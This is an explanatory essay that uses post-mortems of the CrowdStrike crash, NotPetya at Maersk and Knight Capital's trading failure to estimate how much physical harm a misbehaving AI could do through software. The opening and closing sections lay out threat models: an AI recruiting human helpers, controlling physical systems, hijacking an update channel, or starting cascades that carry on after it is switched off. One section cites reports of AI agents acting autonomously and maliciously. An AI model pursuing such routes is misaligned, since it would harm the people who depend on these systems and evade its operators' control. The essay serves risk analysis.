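# What large software outages show about the physical harm a misbehaving AI could do

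## Why outages are evidence about AI, and how to measure their reach

A software outage is a period in which a computer service that people rely on stops working, or works so badly that they can hardly use it. Most outages are small and nobody outside the company concerned notices them. A few have stopped flights, card payments, hospital appointments and emergency calls on the same day. Engineers, regulators and economists study the large ones mainly to prevent the next one. Their findings also bear on a question about artificial intelligence: how much physical harm could an AI system do if it acted against its operators' intentions, by mistake or in pursuit of some other aim, and could act only through computers? (A *misbehaving AI*, for short.)

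A misbehaving AI could hurt people only through things that depend on computers, but many things do. The White House's *Cybernation*, a technical primer from the late 1990s, said that electronic networks already carried air traffic data, financial transactions and the control signals for power grids, railways and pipelines. It said disruptions had so far been "more a nuisance than a nightmare" for most Americans, but that nothing guaranteed this would last.

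### The objection that an AI has no body

Some people think a misbehaving AI could do very little because a program has no body. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay for people who often encounter this view in arguments, gives a typical version: unless someone puts the AI inside a robot, "its options for affecting the real world are very limited", and a system that needs people to maintain it would probably not turn on them anyway. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), also by a writer worried about AI, traces the view to everyday experience with computers that are not dangerous and have no arms or legs.

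A more careful version comes from the study of cyberattacks. In *More Attacks, Less Violence*, Rid (2013) argued that "computer code, on its own, cannot harm a biological system". Code can affect only a technical system that a computer controls, and any destruction has to draw on force or energy in that system, such as the pressure in a pipeline or the momentum of a train, so an attacker needs a suitable target. Rid also argued that damaging machinery through software is specialised work that has to be tailored to the target, and is harder than disrupting software and business processes.

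In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes what an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. His team concluded that it would have to acquire extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. The team thought this immensely hard, though not impossible, and said that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

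Much of this is right. A model on a machine that is not connected to anything cannot stop a train unless somebody acts on the text it produces. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before the worst fears became possible. It also reports that some AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

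The usual reply is to describe how an AI might get people or machines to act for it. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), suggests that AIs could recruit human allies, earn money and operate robots remotely, and asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the more modest point that a robot body is one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators, and that the physical consequences depend on which actions those channels permit. Both replies seem reasonable, but Karnofsky's is speculative and the Sienickis' is abstract, so neither is likely to persuade someone who doubts that software can do much damage.

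Outages are more useful here because they have happened. A large one can begin purely in software, with a bad configuration file, and within hours ground aircraft and stop emergency calls from connecting, without physically damaging any equipment. An essay from the computing association USENIX recounts how the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected airlines, payment systems, hospitals and emergency phone services. This disruption required no body, aims or accomplices. Vermeer's four requirements are for extinction. Serious harm on a much smaller scale seems to need only a weak version of one of them, some influence over systems that people rely on, and it can certainly happen by accident.

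Outages also show a limit of Rid's argument, which is about violence. Violence requires force, but people can be harmed without it. When someone dies of cardiac arrest while the ambulance line is down, the software failure contributed by cutting them off from help. Rid noted that sabotage may aim only to disable machines temporarily, without damaging them, and counted the shift towards such sabotage as a fall in violence. That is fair, but we can't infer from it how many people get hurt.

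A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* proposed that people could stay safe by keeping control of the dangerous "end-effectors" through which an AI would do damage, such as robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories. Judging by past outages, that list would have to be much longer and include ambulance dispatch and pharmacy software. Past outages do not by themselves show whether a misbehaving AI could get into a position to cause one.

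### Faults, fallbacks and the two ways a failure spreads

A *software fault* is an error or a malicious change in code, data or configuration that does not begin with physical damage. The definition covers attacks, such as NotPetya in 2017, and accidents, such as CrowdStrike's mistake. A fault does not always cause an *outage*. For example, a pharmacy's dispensing program might crash at three in the morning and restart before the shop opens.

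One usually leads to the other through a *dependency*, a service or component that another service needs to work. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) describes infrastructures as depending on one another both physically and through information and communications technology. For example, a water pump needs electricity, and it may also need the network that carries its commands, which people are more likely to overlook until it fails.

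A *fallback* is another way of doing the job when the software is down, such as paper, cash or a second network. Ryanair boarded passengers from paper lists during the CrowdStrike outage. A fallback counts only if it works during the outage, which depends on whether staff have practised it, and skills fade without practice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, other US agencies and partners in six other countries, warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If so, adopting AI could make outages worse even where the AI behaves well.

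Faults grow into large outages in two main ways. In a *common-mode failure*, many systems fail together because they share the same weakness or component. For example, if every till in a supermarket chain runs the same program, and the program cannot handle 29 February, every till stops that morning, though no till has affected any other. In a *cascade*, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, if the card network goes down, a filling station cannot sell fuel, so a delivery van stays in the yard and a shop across town runs out of bread. The White House primer compares a cascade to a row of dominoes toppling one after another, and says a common-mode failure is more like upsetting the table and sending all the dominoes to the floor.

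Engineers differ slightly in how they use "common mode" and "common cause". The International Atomic Energy Agency, in a definition quoted in Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure*, uses "common mode" when parts fail in the same manner from a single cause, and "common cause" for the wider class of failures from a single cause. The distinction rarely matters much for software, because identical programs given the same bad input tend to fail in the same way.

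The difference between common-mode failure and cascade matters more, because they require different precautions. A cascade stops at any link that has a working fallback, so the bread would have been saved if the filling station had taken cash. Spares are the standard defence against ordinary breakdowns, but a spare till doesn't help in a common-mode failure if it runs the same program as the till that failed. Using different kinds of equipment does help. The USENIX essay describes a company that ran several kinds of router, with different chips, so that one defect could not take down the whole network. A *staged rollout* also helps, which means sending an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working.

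Real outages often mix the two, with a common-mode failure setting off cascades. Cascades are particularly important for AI because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an AI need not stay active while one unfolds. In a vulnerable enough system, a single action could start failures that spread through existing dependencies, and switching the AI off would then be too late to stop them. They rightly add that anyone who proposes such a case should specify the action, how the failure would spread and which barriers would have to fail.

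It also matters which computers fail. Office computers handle records, bookings, payments and messages. *Control equipment* means the computers that directly command machinery such as valves, breakers, motors or flight surfaces. It is part of what engineers call operational technology. The glossary entry *operational technology* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, covers programmable systems that detect or cause a direct change in the physical environment, such as industrial control, building automation and transport systems.

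CISA groups an industrial operator's computers into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5. The AI used at lower levels is usually a narrower predictive model.

An office outage harms people by withholding a service. A fault in control equipment can do that too, but it can also make a machine do the wrong thing. CISA's examples of systems that can hurt people include the controls of dams, wastewater plants and road traffic. Rid had this second kind of harm in mind, and by his account it is harder to cause, so a tally that counted only wrecked machinery would probably miss most of the physical harm from software faults.

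### An accounting formula for reach

*Reach* is how far a fault's effects extend: how many people it affects, how badly and for how long. News reports tend to give one large number, often a count of crashed machines or an estimate of money lost, and such numbers are hard to compare across cases. A simple product makes it easier to see where the harm in each case comes from:

**harm = users of the faulty component × share whose service needs it × share with no working fallback × harm per user over the duration**

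Take an invented case in which 1,000 pharmacies use the same program and a bad update stops it for five hours.

- *Users of the faulty component:* 1,000 pharmacies.
- *Share whose service needs it:* 60%. The other pharmacies use the program only to count stock, and can hand out medicines without it. That leaves 600.
- *Share with no working fallback:* 25%. Most of the 600 have printed records and staff who know how to use them. The remaining 150 have to stop dispensing.
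- *Harm per user over the duration:* each of the 150 turns away eight patients an hour, or 40 over the five hours.

Multiplying these numbers gives 6,000 patients turned away. If engineers restore the program after one hour and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1,200. If the outage keeps its original length but the update also disables the computers that hold the records for printing, so that nobody has a fallback, the total rises to 24,000. In all three cases, 1,000 pharmacies use the faulty program.

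The last factor needs the most scrutiny because it can be tiny for nearly everyone and very large for a few. Suppose a million customers rely on a phone network to make calls, and a fifth of them have no other way to phone. An outage cuts those 200,000 people off for an hour. If one in 10,000 of them needs an ambulance during that hour, 20 emergency calls fail, and if one failed call in 50 leads to a death, the expected toll is 0.4 deaths, even though the outage is very large by number of users. At the same rates, a ten-hour outage would have an expected toll of four deaths.

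Constant rates are a simplification. A patient whom the pharmacy turns away in the morning can come back that afternoon, but someone who goes without insulin for several days may end up in hospital, so a long outage can do far more harm than its length suggests. Staff who manage on paper for an afternoon may also not manage for a week, so the share with no working fallback rises as the outage continues.

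The factors are also not independent, because the harm per user rises when many users depend on the same software. If one pharmacy closes, its customers can walk to the next one, but they can't do that when every pharmacy in town runs the same program and the program fails. USENIX raises the same worry about hospitals, since neighbouring hospitals that share one software system cannot take each other's patients when it fails. Common-mode failures are therefore worse than a simple count of machines implies.

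*Controlling Cascading Failure* (2002) separates an outage's direct effects on the service that failed from its indirect effects, which appear when other infrastructures cannot deliver their usual service even though they have not malfunctioned themselves. The product above measures only the direct effects. To include the indirect effects of a cascade, one has to calculate it again for each downstream service and add the results, without counting anyone twice. In practice, estimates of the indirect effects are often guesses.

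For control equipment, "users" has to include everyone exposed to the machine, such as a family living below a dam, even if they never use the dam's software. The sum has to be calculated separately for each unit, such as deaths, lost hours or money.

With those allowances, the following sections use the formula to compare cases, mostly to identify which factor was large and which one limited the harm. Post-mortems (written accounts of an incident by the organisation concerned or an investigator) and official inquiries are the best sources on how a fault spread and whom it reached. Comparison-group studies, which compare those affected by an event with similar ones that were not, can estimate the harm per user. Economic models apply the same arithmetic to hypothetical outages, and their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Cases in which software moved equipment can show whether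 a fault reaches the machinery, and incidents involving AI agents can show whether an AI has yet caused a fault.

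## Post-mortems of halted computers: CrowdStrike in 2024 and NotPetya at Maersk in 2017

Two of the best-documented large outages began with an automatic software update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file by mistake, and millions of Windows computers crashed. In June 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. Within about an hour it had disabled most of the computers at Maersk, a Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers. In both cases the victims had let another company's software update itself on their machines, so the harmful update could get in without any new mistake on their part.

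### How one file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. A program called a sensor runs on each machine, and on Windows part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Security companies want this access because it lets them see almost everything the machine does. But an error in that part of the sensor can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in a word processor normally closes only the word processor.

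CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It releases new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends configuration files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. Before the outage, it did not release these files in stages, and customers could not delay them. In *The biggest-ever global outage*, a newsletter article for software engineers, Gergely asked whether CrowdStrike had assumed that a file containing only data could not crash anything.

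The fault dates from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. This version had a new template for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A template works like a form with a fixed set of fields, and each detection rule fills in those fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives enough detail to follow what happened next:

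1. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike had no check that compared the two numbers when it built the sensor.
2. Testing did not reveal the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked normally.
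3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules passed it, because that program also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list (an *out-of-bounds read*), so it picked up whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address.
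5. The address was not valid. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

The sensor checked only whether the address was empty. The stray value was meaningless but not empty, so it passed the check.

CrowdStrike's fixes were small. On the day of the outage, it developed a patch that checks the number of fields, and six days later it added the missing bounds check. Either fix, or a single test case with a specific value in the 21st field, would probably have prevented the crash.

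CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Gergely reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million crashed Windows machines, an average of roughly 109,000 for each minute the file was live.

### Why a staged rollout would probably have caught it

Delta Air Lines, which sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta is seeking damages, but CrowdStrike's own analysis makes the allegation plausible, because any Windows computer with a recent sensor would have crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe.

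A staged rollout serves the same purpose, using customers' machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waited to see whether they kept working, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. CrowdStrike could then have withdrawn the file before it reached the other 8.4 million.

Releasing rules in stages leaves customers who are still waiting for a rule unprotected against the attack it describes. USENIX treats this as a trade-off and argues that a short delay greatly improves reliability, since severe faults generally show up within minutes, though subtle ones can take hours. CrowdStrike seems to have come to agree. It now tests each new rule on a small group of machines, then sends it to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each, and it lets customers decide when and where to accept the files.

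CrowdStrike may have had a warning. Gergely quotes a developer who said that a CrowdStrike update crashed all of their organisation's Linux servers in April 2024, and that CrowdStrike later admitted it had not tested that combination of software. This is weak evidence because it comes from an online comment. Even if the account is accurate, Gergely points out that what one team at a large company learns does not necessarily reach the others.

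Another defence, besides staging, is to make a program refuse a new configuration on restart if that configuration crashed it. The Internet company Akamai used this technique, which it called crash rejection, to solve a similar problem about 20 years earlier, according to USENIX. With something like it in place, the CrowdStrike machines could have recovered by themselves.

### Repair by hand, and Delta's cancelled flights

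Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Each had a copy on its disk, and each time it restarted, the sensor loaded the file and Windows crashed again. Someone had to start the machine in recovery mode, find the file and delete it, which usually required an administrator's permissions. One administrator posted a picture of 120 laptops out of 2,000 that needed this repair. Microsoft released a tool the next day that made the job faster, but many machines were still not working four days after the outage.

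CrowdStrike reported that by the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was more or less back to normal. It includes sensors that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that people had repaired was probably a little lower.

The effects on services were very uneven. Gergely lists a British news channel that could not broadcast, McDonald's restaurants in Japan that closed because their tills had failed, and an emergency number in Alaska that stopped working. Hospitals also lost systems. Delta was by far the worst-hit US airline. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, around 5,000 of them in the first three days, when it was cancelling about a third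 of its schedule. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the disruption lasted five days, and 2LT International News puts the number of affected passengers at 1.4 million.

The faulty file stopped Delta's computers, but Delta's flights were still being disrupted days later, when other airlines that received the same file had largely recovered. The file alone therefore cannot explain why Delta did so much worse. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame outdated computer systems at Delta and say the airline refused their help. They have an obvious interest in this explanation, but some difference of this kind must have mattered.

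Delta puts its loss at $500 million. According to Gizmodo, this is $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, minus $50 million saved on fuel. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million. The two figures measure different things. Delta estimated what the outage cost it, while CrowdStrike estimated what it would have to pay, based largely on a limit in the contract between the two companies. Delta could have lost the full $500 million and still be entitled to only a small part of it.

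The courts have not settled how much Delta lost. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed much of its suit against CrowdStrike to go ahead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as a defeat for the airline, but ch-aviation reports that every claim could proceed towards trial except two that had been withdrawn. A ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The following month a federal court dismissed a separate suit by airline passengers because, according to CrowdStrike (2025), federal airline law overrides state-law claims of that kind, so that ruling is not evidence about who was at fault either.

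### NotPetya reaches Maersk's terminals

Companies that pay tax in Ukraine commonly use a program called M.E.Doc. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, puts its users at about a million businesses. The attackers, whom US intelligence reports link to Russia, hacked the program's maker and took over its update system. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded an infected update on 22 June 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The malware then did nothing visible for five days.

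On 27 June, NotPetya crossed Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes, and within about an hour it had encrypted the machines it reached. It spread by itself, using a flaw in Windows and login details collected from infected machines. The login details let it reach computers whose owners had fixed the flaw. It displayed a ransom note, but paying would not have helped, because its purpose was to destroy. The attackers did not need to direct it once it was running, so cutting them off that morning would have made little difference to Maersk.

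A short staged rollout might not have stopped NotPetya. The method works when the first machines to receive an update fail soon afterwards, as CrowdStrike's would have. A machine with the infected tax program would have looked healthy for five days, and most rollouts would have finished by then. The attackers also controlled the update server, so they could have skipped any staging. Staged rollout mainly defends against accidents and offers much less protection against someone who knows about it and can wait.

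Maersk's computers handled bookings and cargo records, but losing them had immediate physical effects. Seventeen of its 76 port terminals were paralysed. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, and lorries queued outside. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The cranes may still have worked, but they were of little use without records of which container to lift and where it should go. Maersk had lost the records of what was in its containers, and staff had to check by hand, with particular concern about medicines that could not wait, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

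Reports differ on how long this lasted. *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. It also reports that the company's Los Angeles terminal, the port's largest, was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Two days therefore looks too short for Los Angeles, though Skou may have been counting only the time before any cargo moved, or thinking of a typical terminal.

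Maersk and Idaho National Laboratory also disagree about whether the malware affected ships. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) says that the company kept full control of all its vessels and that six of its nine businesses operated normally. The three exceptions were its container line, its terminals and its logistics arm, Damco. The laboratory says that the malware disrupted tugboat and oil tanker operations because it reached onboard computers that communicated with ports. Maersk's tugs and tankers belonged to two of the six businesses it described as unaffected. Maersk had direct knowledge, while the laboratory worked from published reports, but Maersk also had investors to reassure. Neither account suggests that any ship lost its steering or engines.

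The attack also disabled Maersk's booking systems, its main source of shipping revenue. Staff took orders through WhatsApp and personal email accounts and kept records on paper. On 29 June, two days after the attack, the container line could again accept bookings from existing customers. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company lost only 20% of its shipping volume during the outage, according to Steinberg and colleagues. If that is right, improvised workarounds kept most of the business running while it had almost no working computers. At terminals like Los Angeles, however, these workarounds did not work at all for several days.

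### The rebuilding, and the server that survived

After NotPetya struck Maersk in 2017, only eight of the 3,492 computers in its Copenhagen office still worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports this figure from a talk by Adam Banks, a former Maersk executive who led the response. The building's barriers and gates had also stopped working, as had the company's Internet-based phones. Banks said Microsoft found a way to break the malware's encryption, but only one machine at a time, which would have taken too long. Maersk decided to wipe its Windows systems and start again.

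Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte and from IBM joined Maersk's own technicians. Deloitte says it took the malware apart to learn how to prevent reinfection and ran security checks on more than 1,200 new servers. Sales and support staff learned to set up computers so the specialists could work on harder problems. Adam Banks had planned to send the new software to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough in stock.

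Snabe later told an audience at Davos that Maersk had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports. But Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks, Steinberg and colleagues say full recovery took nearly two months, and Banks said it took three. They are probably describing different stages of the recovery. Most staff may well have had a working computer after ten days while technicians were still restoring minor systems in September.

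The best-known story about Maersk's recovery concerns a single server. Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, but it couldn't use them without its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that hold the list of users and control who can log in to what. The company had set these up to copy one another so that if one failed, the others could restore it, but it hadn't planned for all of them to fail at once. The controllers shared the same weakness, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach.

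One copy survived because a power cut had taken it offline. In the popular version, which Steinberg and colleagues repeat, it was in Ghana. In that version, the office's Internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. But Banks said that the surviving copy was in Lagos, Nigeria, where there had been a 48-hour power cut. According to The Daily Swig, Andy Powell also placed it in Lagos when he described the recovery at a London conference as Maersk's head of security.

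Lagos seems more likely, since two senior Maersk executives named it on separate occasions and the case study relies largely on journalism. It is not certain, because the executives' accounts also differ. Powell said the server was flown out in a first-class seat on the next flight, while Banks said a company jet collected the hard drive. A handover in Nigeria might explain how the two countries became confused. All the versions agree that a power cut saved Maersk's only intact copy of the directory. Banks thought this shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks. Even so, restoring the directory took nine days, and Powell said the target should be 24 hours.

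### Maersk's own estimate of its loss

In August 2017 Maersk told investors to expect a loss of $200–300 million from NotPetya, mostly from revenue lost in July. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* narrowed the estimate to $250–300 million, mostly at the container line in the third quarter. The loss was a little under 1% of the company's $30.9 billion revenue that year.

Later figures are higher. Idaho National Laboratory cites a former technology chief at Maersk who in 2019 put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for recovery. In 2025 Infosecurity Magazine reported an estimate from Banks's talk of $700 million for the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue. That is hard to reconcile with a recovery cost of only $30 million. The larger figure might include years of later spending on better systems, which a company would not normally charge against a single year's profit. Some Maersk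 staff reportedly suspected that the official figure was too low.

The annual report's range is still the best estimate of the effect on Maersk's 2017 profit. Maersk formally reported it to investors after the year had ended and explained what it measures. The range covers only Maersk, not the costs to customers and hauliers.

### Comparing the two outages

| | CrowdStrike's file, 2024 | NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 |
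|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Live for 78 minutes | Crossed the network in seven minutes and encrypted machines within about an hour |
| **Breadth** | About 8.5 million Windows machines, at organisations around the world | About 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers, at one company |
| **Data loss** | Stored files survived | Malware encrypted the machines; Maersk recovered much of the data from backups |
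| **Repair** | Delete one file on each machine, by hand | Reinstall or replace each machine |
| **Time to recover** | Number of sensors online about normal after ten days | Ten days for most of the rebuilding, and two or three months for all of it |

The CrowdStrike file disabled roughly 160 times as many machines as NotPetya did at Maersk. NotPetya did far more damage to each one, and a technician who could revive a CrowdStrike machine by deleting a file would have had to rebuild a Maersk one from nothing. (Maersk was also only one victim. Skou said the attack hit about 7,000 companies.)

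Delta claimed a loss of $500 million, well above the loss in Maersk's annual report, even though Maersk had to rebuild everything and Delta's files were intact. Delta's figure comes from a lawsuit and may be too high, but even half of it would be about the same as Maersk's loss. The losses seem to have depended less on the condition of the computers than on how long each business could keep working without them. Maersk could still sail its ships and take some orders over WhatsApp, and delayed containers could still be delivered. An airline that cancels a flight usually loses that day's business for good.

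Destroying data across a whole company takes malware designed for the purpose, but Delta's losses came from a mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields in a file that nobody meant to be harmful. This suggests that an AI with access to a similar update channel could do a great deal of damage without any skill at attacking computers.

### What stopped each outage from spreading further

CrowdStrike limited its outage by withdrawing the file after 78 minutes. Machines that were offline until then never received it. The time of day probably helped too, since the file went out at 04:09 UTC, which was early morning in Europe and just after midnight on the US east coast, when many office computers are off.

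The faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, because the rule that caused the crash was for the Windows sensor. Macs have a further protection, as Gergely explains, because Apple has moved security software out of the kernel, so a crash in the sensor would not normally bring down the machine. Linux has no such general protection. In the April incident, if the developer described it correctly, Linux servers crashed and Windows machines did not, so the Windows crash does not show that Linux is safer. An organisation that runs two operating systems is less likely to lose all its computers to one bad file, although it has to pay for the staff and tools to look after both.

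Maersk also benefited from running different kinds of systems. NotPetya infected Windows machines, and Banks said the company's Linux systems, mainframes and central data storage escaped. Without them, Maersk would have had much less to restore from. However, the index of its backups was on an infected server, so staff could not easily find the surviving data.

It is less clear how much Maersk achieved by shutting down its network. Maersk says its response confined the malware to the container businesses and that it had contained the attack by 28 June. But the malware did most of its damage within an hour, and disconnecting everything took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight according to Banks. The shutdown came too late for most of the container business, though it may have protected some systems that the malware had not yet reached.

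The main limit on NotPetya's worldwide spread was probably that it got in through updates to a tax program. It reached at least 65 countries, but Ukrainian organisations accounted for 75% of reported infections, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A company with no link to anyone who used the tax program was mostly out of danger. This limit would have been far weaker if the attackers had taken over the updates of a program that every country uses.

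### How far to trust a company's own post-mortem

CrowdStrike's account is convincing on technical questions. The company has source code and test records that outsiders lack, but anyone with a crashed machine could check parts of its explanation by examining what the machine was doing when it failed. Within days, as Gergely describes, the researcher Patrick Wardle had identified the instruction that caused the crash and the invalid address behind it, and CrowdStrike's later analysis shows the same instruction. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code, which is useful, although CrowdStrike chose and paid them.

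The root cause analysis is much less informative about why people made the decisions they did. It states that new rules should go out in stages, but doesn't explain why CrowdStrike was already releasing its code this way and not its rules. USENIX asked whether staff had targets for sending out rules quickly, and whether any engineer had argued for a slower method and been overruled. A company expecting lawsuits has good reasons not to answer. More seriously, Delta alleges in its lawsuit that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny, as ch-aviation reports. This is unproven, and CrowdStrike says its contract authorised it to update Delta's systems. A trial is more likely to resolve the question than any post-mortem, because a court can order a company to hand over internal emails.

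Maersk's interim report has a similar gap. It says NotPetya was a new type of malware, against which updates to Windows and antivirus software "were not an effective protection". That may well be true, since NotPetya could use stolen login details. But Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk's own IT executives had warned about outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, partly because the work did not count towards the executives' bonuses. Powell later said that Maersk could not have prevented the attack but could have contained it better.

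The interim report says that there was no "data breach or data loss to third-parties", which most naturally means that no outsider obtained Maersk's data. The Los Angeles Times, summarising what Skou told investors, wrote that no data was lost. That is a different claim, and it is hard to believe given that the company had wiped tens of thousands of computers.

Both companies also measured what was easiest for them. CrowdStrike counted the sensors that had come back online, and Maersk calculated the effect on its own profits. These figures help estimate the number of users of the faulty component, which is the first term in the formula for reach, and to some extent how long the outage lasted. They give almost no information about passengers who missed a funeral or patients whose medicine was in a container nobody could identify.

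## Regulators' findings on money: Knight Capital and failed payments

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, was harmed by computers that kept working, whereas CrowdStrike's file and NotPetya did harm by stopping computers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's software traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes, almost none of them on a customer's instructions, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In a payment failure, the money stays where it is and people can't spend it. Regulators have investigated both kinds of failure, and the precautions that would have helped with one would mostly have been useless for the other.

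### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Some of this went through an order router, a program that split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the fault back nine years in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

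The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

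In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its old flag, an on/off setting attached to each order. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. The flag therefore still switched on Power Peg on that server, instead of the new code.

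When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system registered that the market had already filled the parent orders, but it did not pass this information to the router. The 212 parent orders that reached Power Peg produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Overall, the system made roughly 1,500 trades a second.

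Knight had used a kind of staged rollout, the precaution that would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error. It didn't help Knight, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the exchange's programme began, and a staged rollout reveals only the faults that the early machines could trigger. The dangerous machine was also the one Knight had failed to update, so watching the updated servers would not have revealed the fault.

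### The warning emails and the failed repair

From about 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. How serious this lapse was depends on how many such emails staff received on an ordinary morning. The SEC thought that a procedure for monitoring the emails or a double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

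Once the market opened, senior staff could see that something was wrong because an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order was filling up quickly. The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, together more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

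Knight's technicians then tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market, and in doing so removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made those servers behave like the eighth, because only the new code had kept Power Peg switched off on them. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, and CrowdStrike did much the same when it withdrew its file.

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute. Popper's *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported Knight's lower first estimate, which gives about $9.8 million a minute. At the higher rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The average is crude, because Knight incurred much of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares. Still, Knight had no written instruction to disconnect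 first and look for the cause afterwards, and one would probably have saved it most of the money.

### Why the loss stayed mostly with Knight

Knight lost $460 million, about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had accumulated. According to Popper, this seems to have happened because Knight's own buying pushed up the price of many stocks, which it then had to sell for less than it had paid. Most of the money therefore went to the traders on the other side and stayed in the economy. Delta's loss in 2024 was different because its cancelled flights were a service nobody received.

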